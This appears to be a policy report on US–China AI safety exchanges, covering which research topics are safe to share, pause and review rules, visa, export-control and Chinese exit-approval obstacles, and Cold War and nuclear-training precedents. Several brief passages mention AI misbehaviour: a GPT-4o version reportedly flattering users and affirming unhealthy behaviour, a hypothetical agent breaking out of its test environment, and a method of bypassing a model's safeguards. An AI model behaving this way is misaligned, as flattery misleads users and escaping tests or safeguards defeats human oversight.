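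Many safety techniques also have direct uses beyond safety. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate highly. The method can teach a model to respect free speech or to repeat Communist Party ideology. Interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, has in a few cases inspired designs that are more efficient but no safer. These designs help developers who are short of computing power, including Chinese companies that American export controls have cut off from the best chips.

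RAND argues that keeping a technique secret from China could matter even if it preserves a lead of only a few months, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. It accepts that there is some truth in the objection that secrecy may only delay China, whose highly skilled researchers will probably discover most of the same things eventually. It advises talking about less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting, but concedes that this does not entirely avoid the seatbelt problem.

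Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, is more willing to share technical work. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he argues that if a technique made a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. He also expects useful ideas to come from China, whose researchers have been inventive with much less computing power, so the United States could also lose something by refusing to share.

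The 25% and 2% figures illustrate a principle, and nobody has a scale that could produce them for a real technique. But they help to show where the two arguments conflict. If "25% safer" means 25% fewer accidents per task, a rival that uses the AI system for a third more tasks of the same kind will have about as many accidents as before (0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1). A rival that doubles its use will have 50% more (0.75 × 2 = 1.5). The 2% gain in capability doesn't enter into this calculation. The extra danger comes from the safety improvement itself, because it makes people more willing to rely on the system.

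Sheehan's rule therefore works well when a technique would not change how much a rival uses AI, and less well when the rival is holding back because AI is unreliable. A developer has reason to wait if a test uncovers a dangerous ability, whereas a method that makes a model follow orders more reliably gives a general a reason to put it in a drone. An organiser could use this difference to sort topics, but it will not settle every case, because a good test may also make developers more confident in a model that passes it.

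People will still disagree about how much a small gain to the rival matters. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that the smaller the gap between the two countries, the more easily China could use AI to threaten the United States. Anyone who believes this will worry about even a 2% gain, while someone more afraid of an accident that no government intended will accept it more readily. Better data on leaks would not resolve this disagreement, because the two sides differ over which danger is worse.

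### Rating three projects

Broad areas such as "evaluations" contain both harmless and very dangerous work, so an organiser has to rate each project individually. The ratings should cover how much the work could improve a model, how much sensitive information the researchers need, and what access they need to models, chips or buildings. The worst of the three ratings should decide whether the project can be shared, because a project that cannot improve any model may still reveal the layout of a data centre.

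The ratings below are illustrative.

| Project | Capability gain | Sensitive information needed | Access needed | Where to begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method for verifying compute use | Low | Low on paper, high in a working data centre | None at first | Open workshop |
| Shared incident-reporting format | Low | Low for a blank form, sometimes high for a completed one | None | Open workshop |
| Test for dangerous biological knowledge | Medium | High | High | Keep out of the exchange |

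Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, and rivals can research how to verify it without necessarily improving anyone's AI. In a made-up example, an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations, and a developer says it stayed below the limit. An inspector confirms that the developer used 10,000 chips, that each can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that the run lasted 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Even at full speed, the chips could have performed only about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million), so the claim is true. The inspector has confirmed this without seeing the model, its training data or how efficiently the developer used its chips.

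The hard part is verifying that the developer did not use other chips elsewhere. Researchers from both countries could start on this problem in an open workshop, using published chip specifications and made-up records. One team would invent a data centre and hide some of its computing, and the other would try to find it. Nobody would need to visit a real site until the method had worked in several rounds of this exercise. A site visit would sharply raise the ratings for information and access, and the project would then need a new decision.

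**A shared incident-reporting format.** The two sides would agree on what counts as an AI incident, how to describe its severity and who should hear about it. They could practise on cases that are already public. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI's tests reportedly did not detect that a version of GPT-4o had become excessively flattering, to the point of affirming some users' unhealthy behaviour. A Chinese and an American team could fill in the draft form separately for this case, then compare their answers to find which definitions need more work.

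American participants might well learn more about incident reporting than they taught. RAND pointed out that all three of China's regulations on AI systems at the time required some form of reporting, while the United States was still discussing how to do it. China's experience would be useful to the United States in designing its first scheme.

A completed incident form is riskier to share than a blank one. A report that an AI agent broke out of its test environment could reveal the agent's capabilities, and a detailed one could show others how to repeat the breakout. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) treats unintended disclosure of capabilities as a separate danger from spreading information on how to build more dangerous systems. The workshop should therefore decide which fields each side may leave blank, and the official incident channel should handle the exchange of real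 reports.

**A test for dangerous biological knowledge.** A serious test of this kind includes questions about the steps an attacker would find difficult, along with the correct answers. The testers may also need a version of the model without its usual refusals, since a refusal would not show what the model knows. So the project involves dangerous information and privileged access from the start. A developer could also train a model to do well on the questions, which would teach it the knowledge the test was meant to detect. The stakes are already high because, according to the Singapore Consensus, leading models have outperformed PhD-level experts in helping to develop virology laboratory protocols.

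Sheehan disagrees with leaving this subject out. He thinks that sharing ways to test for abilities such as discovering new pathogens could be among the most valuable results of US–China contact. He has a point, and some Chinese institutions already test whether their models would help with dangerous chemicals, so a careful discussion might reveal less than outsiders assume. But he wants the more sensitive exchanges to take place between governments, and concedes that they could fall back on general approaches to testing if the technical details proved too risky. That arrangement suits officials with security clearances much better than visiting researchers.

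An exchange can still cover the methods used in such a test. Researchers could use questions about ordinary plant biology to study how many attempts to allow a model, how to detect leaked answers and how to report uncertain results. Each side would then write its own dangerous questions and keep them private. Secure testing systems might eventually let one side test the other's model without seeing its weights or revealing the questions to its developer. Such systems are possible, according to the Singapore Consensus, but much of the engineering remains to be done.

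### When a topic stops being safe

A topic's rating may need to change as the work develops. Organisers can foresee some changes, such as compute verification becoming more sensitive when it moves from invented records to real buildings. Discoveries are harder to plan for. Bucknall and colleagues warn that some verification research could uncover properties of a model that its developers did not know about. A project that began by checking a claim might then reveal how to improve the model.

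Events outside the project can also change a topic's rating. Safeguards that seemed adequate while governments saw a technology as harmless can become inadequate once its military importance is clearer, as happened with nuclear research. Ratings can also fall as knowledge spreads. For example, once it is widely known that a model does better when told to think step by step, there is no reason to keep a trainee away from that technique.

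Small disclosures may each reveal little but add up. For example, 50 incident reports from the same company could show which of its defences usually fail. Checking each new document on its own would miss this pattern, so somebody has to keep track of everything the two sides have shared.

Sheehan says close monitoring of the balance between safety and capability will be critical, but he does not say who should do it. Each side should name a technical reviewer who understands the research but has no stake in its success, and who takes advice from the security staff. The project's lead researcher is a poor choice, since stopping would end their work. A security officer without technical training may not recognise a dangerous result, and has little to lose by stopping everything. Researchers on the project should also be able to call for a pause, since they will usually see a surprising result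 first.

Either reviewer should be able to pause the work immediately without the other's agreement, but restarting it should need both. A needless pause delays the work by a few weeks, whereas neither side can take back a method that the other has learned. For the same reason, a reviewer has to see a new result before the researchers share it, which is awkward when the two teams sit in the same room. The simplest answer is to have each team work separately on anything unexpected until its own reviewer has looked at it.

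If the American reviewer pauses a project the morning after an odd result, the Chinese team will guess that the result matters and look at it more closely. The agreement should therefore let either side pause without giving a reason, and include some routine pauses so that an unplanned one attracts less attention. The programme's fixed review points can serve as these routine pauses, provided that nobody has to wait for one before stopping.

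## Choosing participants and getting permission for them to travel

Once the two sides have agreed on a topic, the organiser needs people who can learn it, use it at home and get permission to travel. The last two requirements conflict. China decides which AI specialists need approval to go abroad by judging how important they are to the country, so the people with the most influence in Beijing are often the least able to spend three months in London.

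### Whom to send

The judgements in this table are rough and assume an exchange between China and a Western country.

| Participant | Can learn | Can teach | Influence at home | Chance of permission to travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Basic methods, with time to practise them | Little | Little for several years | Fairly good from China, worse for entering the United States |
| Early-career researcher | A whole method, by carrying out a project | Recent techniques from home | Some, mainly among colleagues | Fair |
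| Senior researcher | How seriously a laboratory takes a risk | A great deal | High | Poor from China's leading companies |
| Staff of a testing institute | Procedures the institute can use at once | The institute's own practice | Direct, over its tests | Depends on whether both governments back the visit |

Students have the most time to learn and are easy for their institutions to spare, but they have no job waiting at home and may not use the skill for years. A senior researcher may be able to tell within days whether a safety team has any say over releases, and people at home will listen to them. But three months is a long time to spare such a person, and there is little point in teaching a laboratory head to set up test software that junior staff will run.

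For a programme that teaches testing, the best participant is usually someone in their first few years at an institute that already tests models, because that person still does the practical work and has colleagues to teach. But the institute may nominate whoever it can most easily do without, or its government may prefer someone whose main task is to report back. A host can reduce both problems by asking the institute for three candidates and giving them all the same practical test before choosing.

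### What existing fellowships offer

AI safety fellowships already run such tests. MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley, says it gives applicants who get far enough in its technical track a coding assessment of three to five hours, and that mentors often add their own interviews and tests. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and about 120, or roughly one in 18, received offers, according to an analysis of MATS admissions.

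MATS accepts citizens of any country, and by its own count roughly half of its fellows are international. It provides J-1 visas, which the United States issues to exchange visitors, for people going to Berkeley, but offers no visa support for London. The autumn 2026 programme ran for ten weeks in both cities. Fellows could then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts about 80% of applicants got one. A newer scheme, the MATS Residency, supports researchers for 6 to 24 months.

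ARENA, a course in London, is for people earlier in their careers. It teaches the machine-learning engineering that safety research requires. According to ARENA, the course lasts four weeks, or five with the optional first week. It took 29 participants in January 2026 and 26 in May. Some participants then move on to MATS or to LASR Labs, a full-time research programme in the same London building. No comparable figures were found for ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, or for programmes in Singapore and mainland China.

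MATS says 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and LASR Labs says 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Both figures are self-reported, and neither fellowship provides a comparison group of similar people who didn't get a place.

The results of alumni surveys can depend heavily on who replies. In 2024, 72 people answered a MATS questionnaire, which was 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes, and 78% of them described their work as alignment or control research. The share among all alumni could have been anywhere from about 36% (0.78 × 0.46), if none of those who didn't answer did such work, to about 90%, if all of them did. A later survey had 123 respondents, and the analysis of it for MATS treats the results as an upper bound because successful alumni were more likely to reply.

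When asked what had helped, respondents to that survey most often cited better research skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional contacts (24) and a mentor's reference (21). A CV, contacts and a reference from Berkeley are most useful with employers who know Berkeley. The employers that MATS lists for its alumni are American and British organisations, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. That suits a fellowship meant to bring more people into the field, but it would not suit an exchange meant to return testers to Beijing. None of these programmes' headline figures include how many foreign alumni went home.

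An organiser could still buy places on an existing fellowship instead of building a new one, if offers went out earlier. MATS planned to make final offers by mid-November for its winter 2027 programme, starting on 19 January. Nine weeks may be enough for someone who needs only a J-1 visa, but it is very little time for someone who also needs approval from an employer and a Chinese ministry.

### Whether participants go home

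The two best-known sets of figures on Chinese AI researchers seem to contradict each other. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 researchers who had taken their first degrees in China, were at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were in China and three were elsewhere.

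*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examines the careers of researchers credited on any of five papers by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Careers were traceable for 201 of them. Of these, 111 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions, and 49 had at some point had an American affiliation. Most of the 49 had gone back to China, and only seven had started in China, moved to the United States and stayed there.

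The difference comes largely from how the researchers found their subjects. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers go to the United States, 900 stay and 100 return, and a company in Hangzhou hires 30 of the returnees. Anyone who studies only that company will find that everybody with American experience came back, although nine in ten stayed. We can learn from DeepSeek's authors where a successful Chinese company gets its staff, but not what share of trainees return.

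The Carnegie sample is biased in the opposite direction. It includes only people who were at American institutions in 2019, so it overrepresents long stayers and omits anyone who had come for a few months and gone home before then. The 87% therefore describes people who had built careers in the United States, many of them with American doctorates, and it is too high for visitors on short secondments.

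Another weakness of the DeepSeek data is that the career histories come from OpenAlex, an automated catalogue of research papers, and some look odd. The authors' American affiliations in 2025 included Boston Children's Hospital and Health First, a medical organisation. The catalogue may have merged people who share a name, though an AI researcher can also work at a hospital.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same two researchers that added two later papers. Of 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Most of the 80 with any American affiliation were now in China, and the length of their stay in the United States did not predict whether they had returned. This is weak evidence that length makes no difference, because only 13 had stayed for five years or more and all of them had written papers for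 DeepSeek. It is still a reason not to assume that keeping a stay short is enough to bring people home.

Open-ended places are risky for an exchange that needs its trainees back. If 20 trainees could stay in the United States and behaved like the people in the Carnegie sample, two would be in China six years later. A secondment is safer because the home employer keeps the post open and keeps paying the salary. Participants also have more reason to return if they can do the second half of their project only at home, such as repeating a test on a Chinese model with a Chinese team. Recruiting in China seems better than recruiting Chinese students already in California, since more than half of DeepSeek's traceable authors in the Hoover figures never left China. Sheehan and Zhuang also saw signs that more of the best Chinese researchers were choosing to stay in China.

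Participants have to return home and also work on safety there. One of the ten returnees in the Carnegie sample is Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which builds some of the strongest Chinese models. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Zegart and Johnston regard such careers as a transfer of knowledge that benefits China at America's expense. Some people in Washington will see an exchange whose trainees all return as a small version of the same problem. The organiser can best answer them with a project file that shows exactly what each trainee worked on, and with a job at home that uses that work.

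### Getting into an American laboratory

US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Showing a Chinese visitor a controlled design in a California office can therefore require the same licence as sending it to Beijing. A conversation can also count as a release.

Universities mostly avoid the problem through an exemption for fundamental research. It covers what arises from research in science, engineering or mathematics, provided the researchers intend to publish and have not accepted limits on publishing for commercial or national security reasons. It does not cover controlled technology that the host already had. It also helps little inside an AI company, where most of the interesting work is secret.

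A programme's own precautions may jeopardise the exemption for fundamental research. If reviewers are allowed to stop the researchers from publishing a surprising result, the researchers have arguably accepted a restriction, and their work may no longer qualify. An American host should ask an export lawyer about the wording before signing the agreement. The partners could also avoid the problem by limiting the joint project to topics that both sides are content to publish in full.

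Export rules can also take effect overnight. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

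Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

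About two weeks later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports (announcement quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then the public had been without Fable 5 for 18 days (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 then returned worldwide, while Mythos 5 remained restricted.

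Eighteen days is about a quarter of a ten-week fellowship. The order also did not distinguish between allies and rivals, so a British tester seconded to Anthropic would have lost access just as a researcher from Beijing would. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. A project plan should therefore name a substitute model from the start, preferably one with open weights that the team has already downloaded.

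### American and British entry rules

A fellowship open to all nationalities cannot guarantee that everyone it selects will be allowed into the host country. Under a presidential proclamation of May 2020, the United States refuses student and exchange visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it links to China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which uses civilian research for military purposes. This includes the J-1, the visa that MATS provides. A candidate who meets all the fellowship's criteria could still be refused a visa because of a past university affiliation, so an organiser should check each candidate's history against the current rules before making an offer.

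The United States also has less formal obstacles. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, reports that Chinese graduate students and researchers in science and engineering are getting shorter visas and more refusals. It also notes a new $100,000 application fee for the H-1B, a visa for skilled workers. The fee makes it harder for an American employer to keep a trainee after the programme, which may suit an exchange that wants participants to go home.

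Participants also face personal risks. Sheehan and Zhuang describe Chinese engineers and researchers who said US customs officers had confiscated and searched their devices or those of people they knew. In a 2021 survey they cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt the US government had racially profiled them. The host should tell candidates about these risks before they accept, and give participants a clean laptop for the journey.

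Britain's Foreign Office runs a separate security check, the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), for people from many countries, including China, who want to do postgraduate study or research in certain sensitive technical subjects. Americans and citizens of several other allied countries are exempt. The scheme covers some AI research, and applicants must describe their planned work. A participant who changes topic halfway through may need a new certificate, which is another reason to settle the project before the visit.

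### Getting out of China

China's controls on AI specialists have tightened in stages:

- **March 2025:** Beijing advised AI executives not to visit the United States because of worries about data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. This was advice and not a ban.
- **May 2026:** Government agencies had begun to require approval before foreign trips by certain founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The story came from Bloomberg's unnamed sources and appears in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*.
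- **15 September 2026:** A new regulation on leaving and entering the country took effect. The government had published it on 31 July (Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026)).
- **28 September 2026:** The spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed approval, even for short trips, according to Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*.

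Prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state companies have needed permission to travel since before the AI boom. In May the government extended the requirement to private companies and chose people by their importance, regardless of rank, so a junior engineer with a rare skill may be on the list while the head of a department is not. The length of the list is not publicly known, and the ministry that Bloomberg asked did not answer.

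The September regulation is a different kind of control, and press reports have confused the two. Prior (2026) wrote in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* that the authorities could stop specialists from leaving if their expertise threatens industrial and technological security. The text is narrower than that. Article 4 lets ministries bar a Chinese citizen from leaving if that person has broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger such security (*Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, Sinocism, 2026, Chinese original with translation). Song and Guan, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, add that the regulation creates no new system of exit approvals, and that nobody can be barred from leaving merely because of their occupation or employer.

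For most candidates, the unpublished approval list is therefore the immediate obstacle, and the regulation matters more after the visit. Song and Guan advise Chinese companies to ask whether a conversation, remote access or a portable device could amount to a transfer of controlled technology. A participant who explained controlled technology to a colleague in London could in principle face a travel ban afterwards. Article 4 sets no maximum length for such a ban, and Article 6 allows the authorities not to notify the person if doing so might affect national security. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company's guide to the rules, found no reported use of this power as of 6 November.

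These controls affect who applies as well as who gets permission. Bloomberg's reporters thought the travel curbs might force ambitious engineers to choose between staying at home and going abroad earlier in their careers. If so, young applicants will be easier to find, but more of them will want to leave before the restrictions reach them, which is a problem for a programme that needs trainees to return. A post held open by a home employer helps to distinguish applicants who intend to return from those who plan to emigrate, because the second group has less use for it.

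Foreigners travelling to China also face risks. Under Article 5, a foreigner who gives false information when applying for a Chinese visa may be barred from entering for one to five years, and lawyers whom Prior cites warn that the same could happen to visitors whose activities don't match their paperwork. The power to stop people from leaving over technology covers only Chinese citizens, but the US State Department warned Americans in September 2026 that China also uses exit bans without a fair and transparent process.

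Researchers who were born in China and have since taken another nationality are natural candidates for a posting in Beijing because they speak the language and know how institutions there work, but they also have the most paperwork to get right. China does not recognise dual nationality, and Song and Guan warn that anyone still using an old Chinese identity card or passport is now more likely to attract checks. These candidates should take legal advice before agreeing to go, and should be able to decline without giving a reason.

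### A Beijing researcher in London, then in Singapore

In a made-up case, a research institute in London invites a tester, three years into her job at a Beijing institute, for three months. She will study how to tell whether a model failed a test because it lacks an ability or because the tester set up the test badly. The project uses harmless questions and publishable methods. The London institute then considers holding the same visit in Singapore.

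| Permission | Who can refuse | In London | In Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave from her job | Her employer | Needed | Needed |
| Exit approval, if she is on the list | Chinese authorities | Needed | Needed |
| Check on what she may share | Her employer, or the commerce ministry if a licence is necessary | Needed | Needed |
| ATAS certificate | UK Foreign Office | Needed if the scheme covers the topic | Not needed |
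| Entry and permission to do the work | UK Home Office or Singapore's authorities | British visa | Probably a Singaporean work or training pass |
| Check on British material | UK export control officials, if a licence is necessary | Before she takes or receives anything in China | Also before the London team brings it to Singapore |
| Use of an American model | The developer or the US Commerce Department | May be refused | May be refused |

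The researcher should ask her employer first, because it knows whether she has to report foreign travel and whether someone else holds her passport. Some DeepSeek staff have had to hand in their passports, according to a report that Prior cites. Until she has an answer, the London institute should not approach the Chinese authorities on her behalf or announce her name. A refusal could embarrass her, and she may not be free to explain it.

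Hosts need to take more care with invitation letters than they used to. Under Article 3 of the September regulation, whoever issues a letter is responsible for its truth and must help the authorities verify it. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) repeats the point in its English summary. It is unclear how China could enforce this against an institute in London, but the researcher would suffer if officials found the letter misleading. If she is coming to run experiments, the letter should not describe the trip as a conference visit.

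Moving the visit to Singapore removes the need for a British visa and the ATAS check. It also requires a Singaporean host and probably a pass, because Chinese citizens can visit Singapore without a visa for only 30 days and three months of research may well count as work. The Chinese permissions stay the same, and the rules on American models may too, since the June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were.

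Moving the visit from London to Singapore may help only a little. Suppose, using invented figures, that the researcher has a 40% chance of getting all her Chinese permissions and an 80% chance of getting the British ones. The London visit then has a 32% chance of going ahead (0.4 × 0.8). If her chance of getting the host country's permissions rises to 95% in Singapore, the visit there has a 38% chance. An organiser with five places to fill would need to invite about 16 such researchers for London or 13 for Singapore, and in both cases would do better to look for candidates who are less likely to need exit approval.

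Chinese officials may not see Singapore as neutral ground for AI researchers. Manus, an AI company that two Chinese founders started in Beijing, moved its headquarters to Singapore before Meta tried to buy it for $2 billion. The Chinese government ordered Meta to unwind the deal and stopped two of the founders from leaving China while it investigated. Officials may remember the case when deciding whether to approve a research visit to Singapore, even though a visit is very different from the sale of a company.

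Holding the visit in Singapore also makes it less useful. In London the researcher could watch a whole team at work and overhear why its members distrust a result. In Singapore she would see only the one or two people whom the institute could spare. If two of them went for the full three months, the institute would lose six person-months of work, which is a lot for one visitor's training.

A third country makes more sense when the host's government is the obstacle, or when Americans, Britons and Chinese all need to meet in person. It also suits short visits like those that solved the sapphire problem. Singapore, for example, already hosts a scientific meeting on AI safety, and a Chinese tester with permission to attend could stay another week to work with the London team. This would require some hotel rooms and a few days of two people's time. Her exit approval would have to cover the extra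 week, and the invitation letter would have to mention it.

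## Limiting what an exchange gives away

Once the Beijing tester has her permissions, the London institute still has to decide which rooms, networks and documents she may use. American institutions faced similar decisions during the Cold War, when they received Soviet scientists and taught thousands of foreigners about nuclear technology. Investigators later tried to work out what knowledge the visitors had taken home. They couldn't determine this precisely, but they learned which kinds of contact carry the most risk.

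### What Soviet visitors learned

The main inquiry into Soviet visitors is the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), often called the Corson report. It reported that Soviet and East European intelligence services, using both open and secret methods, obtained about 70% of the militarily significant technology that the Soviet Union had acquired. Most of the rest came through legal purchases, publications and other Soviet organisations. Only "a small percentage" came from contact with scientists and students.

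The panel took these shares from Senate testimony in May 1982 by Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, a senior intelligence official, and compared them with what it heard in secret briefings from the CIA, the FBI and military intelligence. Six members with the highest security clearances held two further meetings with intelligence officials. In *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982), the six agreed with Inman that scientists and students accounted for very little.

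The evidence behind that agreement was thin. The government committee studying the problem had started work only in late 1981, and it could not yet tell from its records of incidents how much each source contributed. To prove that a visit had done harm, an analyst would have to trace the information through four steps: a Soviet attempt to get it, its transfer, its absorption into Soviet technology and a gain in military strength. American agencies knew a good deal about the attempts but very little about any military gains.

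The panel and the subpanel found visitors who had abused their stay. Some studied subjects outside the agreed field or tried to evade travel limits, and one or two did clearly illegal intelligence work. Neither group could connect any of these cases to an improvement in a particular Soviet weapon.

Screening may also have helped keep losses low. An interagency committee had examined proposed visits from communist countries since the mid-1950s. It formally reviewed about 7% of the programmes it screened and judged about a third of those, or roughly 2% of the total, to pose significant problems. The government usually asked for a change to the research or the itinerary, and the visit went ahead. Because the Corson report covers exchanges that were screened, a programme without screening could not rely on its findings.

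Intelligence officials worried most about long apprenticeships, in which a visitor could pick up the tacit knowledge that papers leave out. The National Academies panel saw the danger in a suspect visitor's "immersion" in a research programme, rather than in a casual look at equipment or data. Immersion is also how the Glasgow physicists learned to measure sapphire, so a host cannot remove the risk and keep the benefit. But it can choose which skill the visitor is immersed in.

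### Why the panel wanted few controls

The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all four of these conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civil and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
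- The United States is the only source, or any friendly country that could supply it has equally secure controls.

Research on monoclonal antibodies was moving fast but had no obvious military use, so it failed the second condition. Aerodynamics was militarily important but mature, so it failed the first. Part of microelectronics met all four conditions. Even for that part, if the work did not need formal classification, the panel would have limited controls to barring certain foreign nationals from government-funded projects and giving the funding agency 60 days to comment on a manuscript, with the right to ask for changes but not to order them.

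The panel kept the list short because controls also slow down the country that imposes them. Researchers who cannot read each other's work repeat mistakes, and good students avoid restricted fields. Secrecy also tends to provide only a limited lead, since others make the same discoveries. A later Academy study estimated that the United States lost 188,000 jobs and $9 billion a year to broad controls on high-technology sales to the Soviet bloc, with no significant gain in security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. Those figures concern trade in goods, so they are weak evidence about the effects of restricting a few visitors.

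The host of an AI exchange could still use the four conditions. For example, a new method for drawing out a model's hidden abilities moves quickly from research to use and can improve products as well as tests. It probably meets all four conditions if an American company has kept it secret and a rival could exploit it within months. It would fail the last condition if a Chinese laboratory had already published something equivalent, and guarding it would then achieve nothing. The topic ratings discussed earlier do not directly cover whether a rival could get the same knowledge elsewhere, so an organiser should add that question.

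### Nuclear training under Atoms for Peace

Under Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, the United States shared civil nuclear technology with other countries and trained several thousand foreigners at government facilities. The number of trainees peaked in the early 1960s. They received only unclassified information, but a few hundred of them studied key technologies such as uranium enrichment and reprocessing, which are also the main routes to bomb material. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that splits easily, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites, sponsored another 65 fellowships in reprocessing between 1958 and 1976.

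Two congressional subcommittees asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, whether training foreigners in nuclear subjects helped to spread nuclear weapons. In *Difficulties in Determining if Nuclear Training of Foreigners Contributes to Weapons Proliferation* (1979), GAO concluded that nobody could accurately estimate the contribution. The auditors had no way to discover what trainees or their governments intended, and they lacked the data and methods to assess the risk. They also found that the government had no system to detect an unusual concentration of students from one country in fields relevant to weapons. An AI programme could fill that gap with little effort by keeping a list of who has studied what.

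In 1977 the IAEA restricted its fellowships in sensitive technologies to people whose countries accepted international safeguards (checks against military use) at the facilities that would benefit. Hosts of AI exchanges could similarly reserve places on their more sensitive programmes for institutions that agree to show how they later use the training.

Some nuclear courses carried much more risk than others. Someone who learns to run a reactor learns how uranium fuel behaves under irradiation, which also produces plutonium, and practises handling radioactive material. With further training in reprocessing, the same person could help recover the plutonium if a government later decided to build a bomb.

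A course on accounting for nuclear material mainly teaches people to notice when some has gone missing. The inspector adds deliveries to the opening stock, then subtracts shipments and the closing stock. For example, if a plant starts with 100 kilograms, receives 20, ships 30 and ends with 88, then 2 kilograms are missing (100 + 20 − 30 − 88 = 2). The course carries some risk because someone who knows how much measurement error inspectors tolerate also knows how much material could disappear unnoticed. But that knowledge helps only a government that already has the material. In AI, the corresponding course would teach people to check a developer's records of computing use rather than to improve a model's performance.

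### Does civil nuclear help lead to weapons?

Researchers later tried to measure statistically what GAO could not. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and eventually to get the bomb, especially if they also faced threats to their security. The link held even for help that many people consider innocuous, such as training scientists, and Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. His earlier dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, suggests that civil help makes a weapons programme easier to start because it leaves a country with trained scientists and a nuclear bureaucracy.

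Earlier studies had left out the most widely available source of help, the IAEA's Technical Cooperation programme. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined its projects and found that countries receiving certain kinds of help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. The fuel cycle runs from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel, including enrichment and reprocessing. Their result fits the common-sense view that the subject of the training matters.

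Both results face the objection that states wanting weapons may seek assistance. *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), published in the same journal as Fuhrmann's paper, contains responses from four scholars and his reply. An invented example shows how the figures could mislead. Suppose 10 out of 100 countries want a bomb, and all 10 seek and receive civil help, as do 30 of the others. Five of the 10 then start a weapons programme, which they would have done without any help. Of the 40 countries that received help, 12.5% have a weapons programme, compared with none of the other 60, even though the help had no effect.

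Brown and Kaplow's finding does not prove that help with the fuel cycle leads countries to seek nuclear weapons, because a government that already wanted a bomb would be especially likely to ask for that help. Researchers can compare countries that face similar threats, or check whether the help came before the interest in weapons, but it is rarely clear when a secret interest began. Very few countries have built nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can also strongly affect the estimates.

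In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) accepts that energy programmes give a country more technical capacity, but argues that their political effects limit the risk of proliferation. For instance, a country with a civil programme is watched more closely and has more to lose from sanctions. Hymans (2011), who studied Yugoslavia, goes further, arguing that civil cooperation can hold back a developing country's weapons capacity, partly because it gives scientists more opportunities to leave. That effect would not reassure the organiser of an AI exchange, who needs the trainees to go home.

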